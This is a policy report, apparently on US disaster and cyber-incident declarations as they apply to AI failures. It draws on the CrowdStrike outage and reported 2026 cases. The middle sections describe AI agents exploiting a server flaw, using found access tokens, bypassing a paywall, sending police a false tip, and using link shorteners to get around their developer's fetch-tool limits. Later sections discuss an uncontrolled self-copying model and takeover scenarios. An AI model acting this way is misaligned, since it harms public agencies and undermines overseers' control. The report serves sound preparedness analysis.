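Just after midnight on the US East Coast, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of new detection settings for its Falcon software. The settings called for 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing item from a part of memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows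 machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and governments.

In Alaska, state troopers warned that many 911 centers were not working properly and published other numbers to call. New Hampshire's 911 service also had trouble. Phoenix lost its computerized dispatch system, so staff dispatched police officers manually.

Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-urgent surgery and appointments for the day. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who were monitoring hospital networks from outside, later reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. They found that most affected services were back within six hours. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that those networks ran its software, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

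Airlines took longer to recover. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million. Its crew-tracking system had fallen so far behind that the airline struggled to match pilots and flight attendants with planes even after many of its computers were working again.

States mostly dealt with failures in their own computer systems. Texas closed driver's license offices, and Maryland closed its courts to the public. The mayor of Portland, Oregon, declared a city emergency. CISA worked with CrowdStrike and state and local governments on the repairs, and warned that criminals were using the outage to send fraudulent messages. No governor seems to have asked for a presidential declaration, and President Biden made none.

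#### Why somebody had to visit each machine

CrowdStrike found the error and supplied the fix much faster than anyone else could have. But withdrawing the faulty file only stopped more machines from failing. A machine that had already received it crashed every time it started, usually before it could download the correction. Some recovered after as many as 15 restarts. For many others, a technician had to start the machine in a special recovery mode and delete the file.

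Encrypted disks made this slower, because the technician also needed a 48-digit recovery key. Some organizations kept their keys on servers that had crashed too. Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB drive, but someone still had to plug in the drive. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows software was back online by July 25.

This part of the work was local, like clearing fallen trees. A hospital's own technicians knew where its machines were and which ones the emergency department needed first. The bottom-up sequence would have suited this work fairly well if counties had spare technicians to lend, as they lend fire crews.

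Few faulty AI models would need such visits, since the developer could usually fix them on its own servers. But CrowdStrike's customers could at least tell which machines had failed, because those machines showed a blue error screen.

### Would a declaration have helped?

The outage would probably have met the requirement of demonstrable harm. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that it cost the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion in direct losses.

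The finding about resources would have been harder to make because large organizations had their own technicians and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. If most hospital services were back within six hours, the secretary probably could not have finished consulting the National Cyber Director before the worst was over. A declaration would have been more useful to a small hospital or a rural 911 center with one technician and several hundred machines. CISA could have paid contractors to go there, especially if it had already signed standby contracts.

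By then the fund had received about $60 million, or roughly $7 for each disabled machine worldwide. That could have paid for many technicians in places that were short of them, but it would have covered little if every affected organization had applied.

### The words "without lawful authority"

The secretary's lawyers would also have had to decide whether the outage counted as an "incident." The 2021 law uses the definition in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, where it applies to the security of federal agencies' information. An event qualifies if it puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or a computer system in jeopardy, or is about to, and does so "without lawful authority". It also qualifies if it violates, or is about to violate, a law or a rule about security or the proper use of a system.

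The CrowdStrike update made systems unavailable, but customers had installed Falcon and agreed to receive updates. On a narrow reading, CrowdStrike therefore had lawful authority to send the file. The jeopardy test would then cover an intruder who disables systems but not an authorized vendor that does so by mistake.

Much of the 2021 law supports the narrow reading. The secretary has to tell Congress who the perpetrator was, if known, and several of the fund's listed uses make sense only after an attack. *Senate Report 117-257*, on a bill to create the fund, describes the fund's purpose as helping organizations recover from "significant cyber attacks and breaches".

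On a broad reading, the question is whether CrowdStrike had authority to disable the machines. It did not, because its customers had agreed to updates that would protect their computers, not to a crash. The phrase still has a purpose on this reading, since it excludes people who are entitled to interfere with a system, such as police officers with a warrant or a tester hired to break in. The same part of the U.S. Code defines information security as protection against, among other things, unauthorized disruption, and CrowdStrike's customers had not authorized the disruption that the update caused.

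CISA's proposed rule for CIRCIA uses the same phrase in its definition of a cyber incident, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. AmpereSec's *Reporting Cyber Incidents under DHS CIRCIA’s Proposed Rulemaking* describes two relevant exemptions from the rule's reporting requirement, one for lawfully authorized government activity and one for incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner. These look a lot like the cases of the police officer and the hired tester, which fits the broad reading. But a software company could argue that it, too, was acting in good faith at its customers' request.

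A vendor's authority to install an update may differ from one customer to the next. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia for computer trespass, among other claims, alleging that CrowdStrike had installed the file even though Delta had turned off automatic updates. In May 2025 a state judge let the trespass claim proceed without deciding whether Delta's account was true. If it is, CrowdStrike may have had authority to install the file on other airlines' computers but not on Delta's.

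The violation test does not contain the phrase. If CrowdStrike broke a customer's security procedure, such as a rule that staff must test every update first, the outage could qualify under this test. Read literally, the test would also cover an employee who shares a password, but the requirement of demonstrable national harm would rule out such small cases. However, it is unclear whose policies count, and a vendor can make a terrible mistake while following every written procedure.

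The broad reading fits the wording at least as well as the narrow one. A cautious government lawyer would probably still choose the narrow one, because so much of the law is about attackers. In practice the secretary's view would matter most, because a hospital that received free technicians would have no reason to sue, although Congress or the GAO could object to the spending.

PPD-41 would be easier to apply, because its definition of a cyber incident omits the words "without lawful authority". Agencies could use the directive to coordinate their response to a vendor's mistake, but not to draw on the fund.

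### AI agents with valid access

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, often through an account somebody has given it. Suppose a state asks an agent to tidy up its benefits database, and the agent deletes 40,000 current cases. On the narrow reading, the agent had lawful authority because the state gave it access. On the broad reading, it lacked that authority because being allowed to tidy up the database did not entitle it to delete current cases.

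This incident is more likely to meet the violation test than CrowdStrike was, because an organization can write rules for its agents. If the state forbids agents from deleting records without a person's approval, the deletion breaks that policy. The definition does not require the violator to be human or to intend harm. An agent that breaks into a system nobody gave it access to, as some did in 2026, is an easier case on either reading.

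A model that only gives bad answers is harder to fit under the cyber incident declaration. When a faulty model puts urgent patients at the bottom of a queue, the hospital's records are intact and its computers are running. The U.S. Code defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. The hospital wanted the model to order the queue, which makes it harder to argue that the queue has lost its integrity.

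| Event | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers lock a hospital's files | An incident | An incident |
| A vendor's faulty update crashes computers | Probably not, unless it violates a law or policy | An incident |
| An agent deletes records with access it was given | Probably not, unless it violates a law or policy | An incident |
| A model puts patients in the wrong order | Probably not, unless it violates a law or policy | Uncertain |

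CISA could start work on the state's deleted database the same day, before anyone decided whether the incident met the definition, because the 2021 law leaves the agency's ordinary powers unchanged. Its staff helped in much the same way after the CrowdStrike update. The fund could pay for outside technicians and new software only if the incident met the definition. Hospitals with a badly ordered queue would mostly need nurses and clerks to go through it again, and the fund's list of uses mentions neither.

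## AI agents on government websites in 2026

On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that agents running on its Claude models had acted on other organizations' websites in ways nobody had asked for. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The agents applied for visas, sent the police a false tip about a murder and took data that a state normally sells. The harm was very small, but an incident that began inside one company affected a city, at least two states and the federal government. None of these governments seems to have known that an AI model was responsible until Anthropic told them.

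### What the agents did

The agents were working for Anthropic itself, in tests or on its employees' own projects. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- working around a restriction to get data that required an access token or a fee; and
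- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for Claude.

The false tip is the best documented case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's disclosure and the news coverage, the tip came from an automated test on July 18. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one was a Philadelphia page about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name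 and contact fields empty and sent the form.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the cases in which a model was trying to get something. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server. It found a script there that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and then used a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests to the server behind the map.

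Persistence is a weaker explanation for the false tip, because the model faced no obstacle. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task. If so, the main fault was in the test, which used live websites and gave the model incomplete instructions.

Anthropic dealt with the source of the problem without help from any government. It cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), and will restore it only after confirming that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. Stopping the problem at its source was easier here than in most incidents, because Anthropic controlled the models and the tests and had no customers who would lose a service when the tests stopped.

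### Who noticed, and when

Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request, and did not say how many there were. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. Four of the government bodies have since been publicly identified, and the local government with the property map is probably a fifth.

| | What Claude did | When Anthropic told them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
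| US State Department | Submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | October 8 | Confirmed that it had processed none of them |
| Philadelphia police | Submitted a false homicide tip on July 18 | October 7 or 8 | Found the tip in their records and criticized the delay |
| Georgia Secretary of State | Took vote totals without paying the fee | Weeks before October 25 | Said the voter registration system was not involved |
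| Virginia Department of Education | Sent fake public records requests | By October 9 | The governor ordered a statewide plan on October 23 |

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the Philadelphia police nine or ten days later (the police give the date as October 7, Anthropic as October 8). The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. If companies had been required to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery, the police would have been told by September 29, still more than ten weeks after the model sent the tip.

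Searching more thoroughly helps companies find such cases sooner, but it is expensive. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The Next Web also pointed out that reporting duties, including those under Europe's AI Act, begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that searches less thoroughly therefore has less to report. Conrad Stosz, who used to head the federal government's center for AI standards and now works at the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

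The governments had much less information than Anthropic did. Philadelphia's tip site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was the right outcome, but it also meant that no investigator had a reason to wonder who had sent it. The police could find the tip quickly once Anthropic told them about it. An AI company's logs and a local agency's records each held part of the evidence, but only the company could tell that there had been an incident.

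Virginia officials came closest to noticing the AI agents. WHRO's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia’s education department* (2026) quotes a department spokesperson describing "an influx in nonsensical or incomplete communication requests" over several months, some of them through the department's public records portal. Some of these may not have come from Claude. Public offices routinely get strange messages, so a clerk who gets more than usual has no obvious reason to suspect an AI company in California or to ask whether other states are getting them too.

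Fake records requests take up clerks' time. Virginia agencies normally have five working days to respond to a request, so they cannot put off the ones that look odd. If agents sent 50 fake requests to each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties, and a clerk spent 20 minutes on each request, a county would lose about 17 hours of work and might put it down to a busy week. The country would lose about 52,000 hours, worth roughly $2 million at $40 an hour. Calculating that total would require either the company's logs or reports from thousands of counties.

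### Georgia's election data

Georgia's case became public on October 25, nine days before the midterm elections. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Claude had taken aggregate vote counts, which the state sells to the public. An employee had been using Claude to collect public data for a statistics project. Without being asked, Claude requested an access token and used it to query a paid dashboard. Georgia officials and Anthropic agree that Claude bypassed a paywall. Anthropic said Claude did not reach the voter registration system or change any voting records.

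The state's statement also distinguished public election data from voter registration. Officials said there had been no foul play, according to Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026). That seems a fair description of the harm, since taking vote totals without paying for them does not affect an election. However, a reader who saw only "voter data" in a headline could easily have feared something worse.

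The argument was mostly about timing. Anthropic had told the Georgia Secretary of State's office and the White House weeks earlier. A source told Curi and Isenstadt that administration officials had urged the Georgia office to disclose the incident sooner, and that it had not done so. Georgia may have had a decent reason to wait, since an announcement about AI and election data could damage public confidence more than the incident itself, but the news then came out even closer to the vote.

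The delay also mattered to other states. Anthropic's October 9 disclosure mentioned a state agency's dashboard without naming the state, so election officials elsewhere had no particular reason to think of their own. With earlier notice, a state that sold election data through a similar dashboard could have checked whether visitors could get a token without paying. Neighboring states can see a flood on the news, but for this incident they depended on what Anthropic, Georgia and the White House chose to tell them.

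### Virginia's plan and the case for federal action

Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger signed an executive order on October 23. It directs the state's secretary of public safety and homeland security to write a plan for preventing and responding to cyberattacks and for making critical infrastructure more resilient (StateScoop, *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks*, 2026). The order also creates a Cyber Consortium, in which emergency managers and other public safety officials will work with state agencies, universities and companies.

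The secretary and the state's AI task force, which Spanberger set up in September, will hold regular briefings with AI companies, researchers and regulators. Virginia will also work with universities and other states to assess how ready they are for AI-related cyber risks, including those from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities.

The order calls for planning and does not declare an emergency. Spanberger said the state understood that the agents had accessed no sensitive information, but that she was "no less concerned about the future risks". Most of the plan would be useful regardless of what causes the next failure. The regular briefings may help most with an incident like the one in October, because they give Virginia a direct contact at the companies that would know about it first.

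Spanberger had already argued that states cannot deal with AI's risks alone. In a letter to Congress on September 22, more than two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, she asked for a much larger federal role in regulating AI. When she issued the order, Spanberger, a Democrat, also said there had been "no leadership from this President and his allies in Congress".

The October incident supports part of her argument. Virginia could see some odd requests but not their source, and it had no authority over tests a company was running in another state. If Anthropic had refused to stop, the state would have had to block the agents from its own websites or go to court. However, Spanberger was asking Congress to regulate AI developers, which is different from asking FEMA for help. Virginia had not run out of staff or money, so a disaster declaration would have given it nothing it needed.

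### The White House's reporting demand

The Trump administration also responded to the incident through its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, which announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement, which called this process "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation". The task force told Anthropic to be open with the affected organizations and the public, and to provide "remediation services" to those organizations and any Americans who had been harmed.

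This looks a little like the system for oil spills, but that system is based on a statute, while the task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. Curi and colleagues noted that the task force did not explain how it would enforce its demands or what the penalties would be. It also gave no threshold for what counts as an incident. Taken literally, its demands would require a company to report every spam message its models sent.

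The statement did give the companies somebody to call. The task force's co-chairs include a Pentagon undersecretary and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. None of the three runs FEMA or CISA, which have the regular contacts with state emergency managers. If an AI failure put patients at risk, the White House might hear from the company within hours, but the task force would then have to rely on other agencies to warn county hospitals.

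### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The incident was more serious than the one in Philadelphia, and Australia waited about as long to hear about it. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

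In both cases, roughly three months passed, and the government heard about the problem from outside. Australia's complaint carries more weight because its portal held health data. A national government can also change the law for companies that do business in its country, while Philadelphia's police could do little more than issue a statement. But the national government was no better placed than the city to notice an agent that came in over the internet.

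OpenAI has since asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, The Next Web reported. Researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

### AI-enabled attacks and outages in the autumn

Nobody intended the agents at Anthropic and OpenAI to do harm, but over the same months criminals and other attackers were deliberately using AI agents to do it. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in such attacks from September and found them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not a new kind of attack. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI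 issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

In mid-November, a series of outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration, among others. Many state and local governments lost email, and some also lost shared files and Microsoft Teams. Quinlan (2026) reported in *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* that problems in IT administration, not attacks, caused the outages. Airlines canceled more than 10,000 flights. Some criminals exploited the confusion by setting up lookalike web addresses that delivered malware.

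AI's connection to the outages is indirect. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity, told reporters that 17,060 software vulnerabilities were disclosed in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier. He attributed much of the increase to better AI tools for finding them. Attackers can't practically exploit about 90 percent of these flaws, but each one can still require a small IT department to test and install another patch. Rose's organization therefore expects more downtime and advises governments to have a backup way to communicate.

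People online predicted a global blackout for November 17, and some cited a FEMA emergency test as evidence. The blackout did not happen. In a real failure with no visible cause, emergency managers would have to correct rumors like this one before they knew the cause themselves, and they might have to do it without email.

No governor or president appears to have declared an emergency over the agents, the attacks or the outages. The Secretary of Homeland Security does not seem to have declared a significant incident either, although deliberate attacks fit that definition much better than a vendor's mistake does. But the attacks had many victims and probably many unconnected perpetrators, so the secretary may not be able to treat them as related incidents and add up their harm.

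### Reporting an AI incident in California

California already requires some AI developers to report incidents to an emergency agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

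SB 53, as enacted, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

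A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

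The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, so the warning may go to a police department in another state. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek.

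Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law does not limit this to Californians, so a records clerk in Virginia could in principle use the same reporting system as Anthropic. But the report must explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a clerk looking at a strange email could hardly do. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

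New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It was due to take effect at the start of 2027, too late to cover the October disclosure.

### Would the October incidents have been reportable?

SB 53 almost certainly does not cover the incident. Nobody stole the models' weights, and there were no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. Anthropic arguably lost control of some of its agents for a time, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

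These behaviors come closest to the fourth kind of incident, because it does not require actual harm. The false tip was deceptive, but the model sent it to the police, and the definition covers only deception of the developer. The use of link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's fetch tool fits better, because the limits were Anthropic's own controls and a shortened link hides its destination. It would still be hard to argue that opening a blocked web page showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic considered all of these behaviors much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had reported in July and September.

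It is also unclear whether the law covers the model that sent the tip, because Anthropic does not appear to have published how much computing power it used to train Claude Haiku 4.5. If the amount was below the threshold, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report a critical safety incident involving the model.

If the tip had looked more convincing and named a real person, and police had injured that person during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. But the law does not define loss of control, and the company could have replied that the model was doing what its instructions allowed. A rule based on injury also depends on luck, since the model would have behaved much the same whether the tip went to a detective or a spam folder.

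Anthropic would have met the deadline. Fifteen days from September 28 was October 13, and by then the company had told Philadelphia's police and published its account. Whether OpenAI would have met the deadline for the Medicare breach depends on when it discovered the breach. That breach probably would not have qualified either, because its direct effects were minor.

A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave out a spam message and some unpaid fees, but the omission of the faulty hospital model is more worrying. If an update put urgent patients at the bottom of the queue in thirty states and 200 of them died, the death toll would be far above the threshold of 50. The model would have done its assigned job badly, without helping with a weapon, evading anyone's control or doing anything resembling murder or theft. The developer would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell Cal OES, unless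 lawyers stretched "loss of control" to cover a model that makes mistakes.

### What the other 49 states would learn

Cal OES must review each report it receives, and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". SB 53 does not let the office order a developer to withdraw a model or demand a list of affected customers. In its ordinary emergency role, the office could still warn California's counties and advise the governor on whether to declare a state of emergency. It also already has the FEMA contacts needed for a request for federal aid.

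This gives California a head start, since several of the largest AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have their headquarters there. The other 49 states have no right to see the reports. "Appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own, and Cal OES does not have to share the reports with anyone else, even the federal government. When deciding whether to share them, it must give serious weight to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

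The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so an official in Georgia could not get one through a records request. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. That might help lawmakers see which kinds of incident are becoming more common, but it would come far too late for a hospital deciding whether to stop using a model.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a report might describe a flaw that others could exploit. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organizations partly for that reason. Cal OES could still warn another state's emergency agency without publishing the report or sharing the technical details. The warning would need to identify the model and version, the kinds of organization using it, and what staff should check.

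A company that spills oil reports to one national center, whichever state's coast is at risk. The closest equivalent for state cybersecurity staff may be the Center for Internet Security. Quinlan reported that it briefed state, local, tribal and territorial officials during the November outages. A similar briefing could carry a warning from California to the rest of the country within a day. Cal OES would probably have to ask a federal agency to pass the report along, because SB 53 does not list the Center for Internet Security or any other state's emergency office as a recipient.

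## Two AI scenarios taken through the declaration steps

The AI agents that reached government websites in 2026 did so little harm that no governor had reason to ask for federal aid. Two hypothetical incidents, one with victims in every state and one with no victims yet, are a harder test of the declaration process.

The first scenario is a faulty update. On a Sunday night, a developer releases a new version of a widely used AI model. Hospitals use the model to sort referrals, benefits offices use it to check applications, and 911 centers use it to suggest how urgent each call is. The new version gives more wrong answers, but they look reasonable. Nine days pass before anyone traces the errors to the update. The developer then restores the old version within an hour. By that time, people in every state have waited too long for an ambulance, missed urgent appointments or lost their food benefits.

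The second scenario is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. A developer tells the White House that a copy of one of its models is running on computers rented from other companies, in several states and possibly abroad. The developer cannot direct the copy or shut it down. As far as anyone knows, the copy has done no harm, but nobody can predict what it will do next.

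| Step | Faulty update | Uncontrolled model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Slow, because each office sees only a few odd cases | Immediate for Washington, but only because the developer reports it |
| Local response | Staff go back to manual work and recheck decisions | Almost nothing to do |
| State response | Extra staff and warnings, but little help from other states | Warnings and checks on backup systems |
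| Governor's request | Possible for an emergency, though many states may seem to be coping | No obvious governor to make it |
| Damage assessment | Not required for an emergency, and would miss most of the harm | Nothing to assess |
| Presidential decision | Could declare an emergency, but not a major disaster | Could name a lead federal agency; a declaration would add little |
| Aid delivered | Federal staff, technical advice and money for emergency protective measures | Little or none unless the model disrupts services |

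### The faulty update

Detection is slow because no single office has enough cases to reveal the pattern. Suppose a typical hospital has four seriously delayed referrals in an ordinary week, and the faulty update adds two. If delays happen independently, the hospital would have six or more in about one ordinary week in five, so six would not alarm anyone. It would need about nine weeks of records before the increase was clearly too large to be chance. Across 2,000 such hospitals, the normal total would be about 8,000 a week, and chance would rarely change it by more than 300. The faulty update would raise it to about 12,000 in the first week.

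Real delays rise everywhere during a flu outbreak or a holiday week, so an analyst would have to rule out other causes. Knowing which software and version each hospital was using would help. No agency seems to collect delay figures across hospitals, benefits offices and 911 centers, so the developer might well find the fault first, through its own tests or customers' complaints.

It can take weeks to understand why an AI system has gone wrong, even after someone notices the problem, according to In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. The plan describes what to do with the system while experts look for the cause. For a 911 center, it could be a single page listing who can switch the model off and which printed questions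 call-takers should use instead.

With a plan like that, the local response works well. A dispatch supervisor can stop using the model without knowing what is wrong with it. Finding the people who have already received a wrong answer takes much longer. If a county benefits office processed 900 applications in the nine days, and rechecking each one takes a caseworker 15 minutes, the office has 225 hours of extra work. Four caseworkers could finish in about seven working days if they processed no new applications during that time.

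The state can also do a lot. The governor can tell state agencies to stop using the model, warn private hospitals and move staff to the offices with the longest backlogs. Mutual aid would help much less, because every other state is also short of caseworkers and dispatchers.

The process stalls again at the governor's request. An emergency declaration needs no damage assessment, and nine days of confusion would still leave about three weeks before the final deadline, but the governor must find that an effective response is beyond the capabilities of the state and its local governments. A rural state with few spare dispatchers might show this easily. A large state might be able to respond without federal help by paying overtime and delaying other work, so it might not qualify even if more of its residents had been harmed.

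If enough governors asked, the president could declare emergencies under the law's broad wording, or encourage the other governors to apply, as Trump did during COVID-19. A Section 501(b) declaration, which needs no request, would have a weaker legal basis. FEMA would also ask whether the federal health and agriculture departments could handle the problem with their own programs.

By the time the president decided, the developer would probably have restored the old version, so federal aid would mainly help with the backlog. Nurses could recheck referrals, and federal benefits staff could help counties reread files. This is ordinary consequence management, and it could save lives if some of the misplaced referrals were for cancer or heart disease.

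### The uncontrolled model

The loss-of-control scenario reverses this order. Federal officials hear about it first, and a county sheriff may never see anything wrong. Even if one of the data centers is in the sheriff's county, it would look the same as the day before, with the same machines running programs for thousands of other customers.

The closest equivalent to a local first responder is the company that rents out the computers. It can stop serving a customer, and it knows its own equipment far better than any government does. But if the copy is running on several companies' computers, they would all have to act, and some may be in countries where US officials can only ask for help. The Justice Department could seek a court order if there was evidence of a crime, but that would take time and work mainly within the United States.

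A governor would struggle to fill in a request. The governor could ask for aid before anyone is hurt, as with a hurricane. But a hurricane has a forecast track, so the governor can ask for generators and water in the counties along it. With the uncontrolled model, no state has better grounds to ask than any other, and it is hard to say what the aid would be for.

The president can act without a declaration and could name a lead federal agency under PPD-44. If the model had broken into other organizations' systems or disrupted them, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also consider a significant incident declaration. Neither step would give the government a new power to make a company turn off its computers.

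It is also unclear who would lead. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is an obvious candidate. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton heads it, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). Its duties include coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

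But CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. In this scenario, the task force might persuade the developer and the computer companies to cooperate, but a water utility in Ohio would probably expect any warning to come from CISA or the state.

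A state could use that warning even if it could do nothing about the model. Utilities could check that they can run pumps and valves by hand, and 911 centers could test their backup telephones. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can regain control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". In the impossible cases, he argues for immediate investment in resilience, to limit what the AI system could attack. Hospitals, utilities and local governments, which had little to do at the start, would do much of that work.

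If the model began disrupting services, the usual sequence would work again. Each town would have a failed pump or a broken dispatch system, and a governor could describe what the state needed. The process therefore helps most after a loss of control has become a disaster, and very little while someone might still prevent one.

### Research on planning for a loss of control

Researchers had noticed many of these problems before the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. The paper presented three scenarios and examined how officials would find out about each, what they could do and what was missing. The first was a loss of control over a model that was speeding up AI research. In the second, a foreign country stole a powerful model's weights. In the third, people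 used a publicly released model to develop biological weapons.

They found gaps at every stage. Employees of AI companies would probably see the warning signs first, but the government might hear about them late or not at all. An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, or might pass it to a senior colleague who did not understand why it mattered. There were few plans for what to do next, and AI risks did not appear in the National Preparedness Report, FEMA's regular review of the country's readiness.

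Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations. To improve detection, they proposed regular government interviews with AI developers' staff, auditors stationed inside the companies, and a hotline whose staff could recognize an AI emergency. They also wanted a federal AI emergency office, plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. Finally, they recommended protecting model weights, training officials and working with other countries.

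Their loss-of-control scenario is more extreme than the hypothetical one above and ends in an AI takeover. They call it illustrative and say that particular version is unlikely. The practical gaps do not depend on it, since an official with nobody to call would have the same problem in a much smaller incident. All three of the review's scenarios are about national security, so it is less useful to a county whose benefits software is making mistakes.

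In July 2025, the research organization RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025). The report covers only cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It examines detection, escalation and containment separately and makes recommendations to governments and developers for each.

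| Stage | Gaps they found | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No agreement on the best warning signs; few independent checks on developers' own tests | Agree on a definition and detection criteria; standardize tests; share more information; track computing resources |
| Escalation | Companies have different procedures; no clear threshold for an emergency response | Write escalation procedures and practice them; consider mandatory reporting; protect whistleblowers; coordinate across sectors and countries |
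| Containment and mitigation | Ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough; late detection may make containment ineffective | Prepare fast and flexible containment measures; do more research on containment; protect model weights; improve safety practices |

Much of the trouble with the uncontrolled model comes from the missing threshold. In an ordinary disaster, the president steps in when the governor finds that the state cannot cope. That test is imperfect, but everyone knows it exists. In a loss of control, the developer, the computer companies and the White House could each wait for a clearer sign of danger, because nobody has agreed in advance what would count as one.

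### Rehearsing a crisis in Washington

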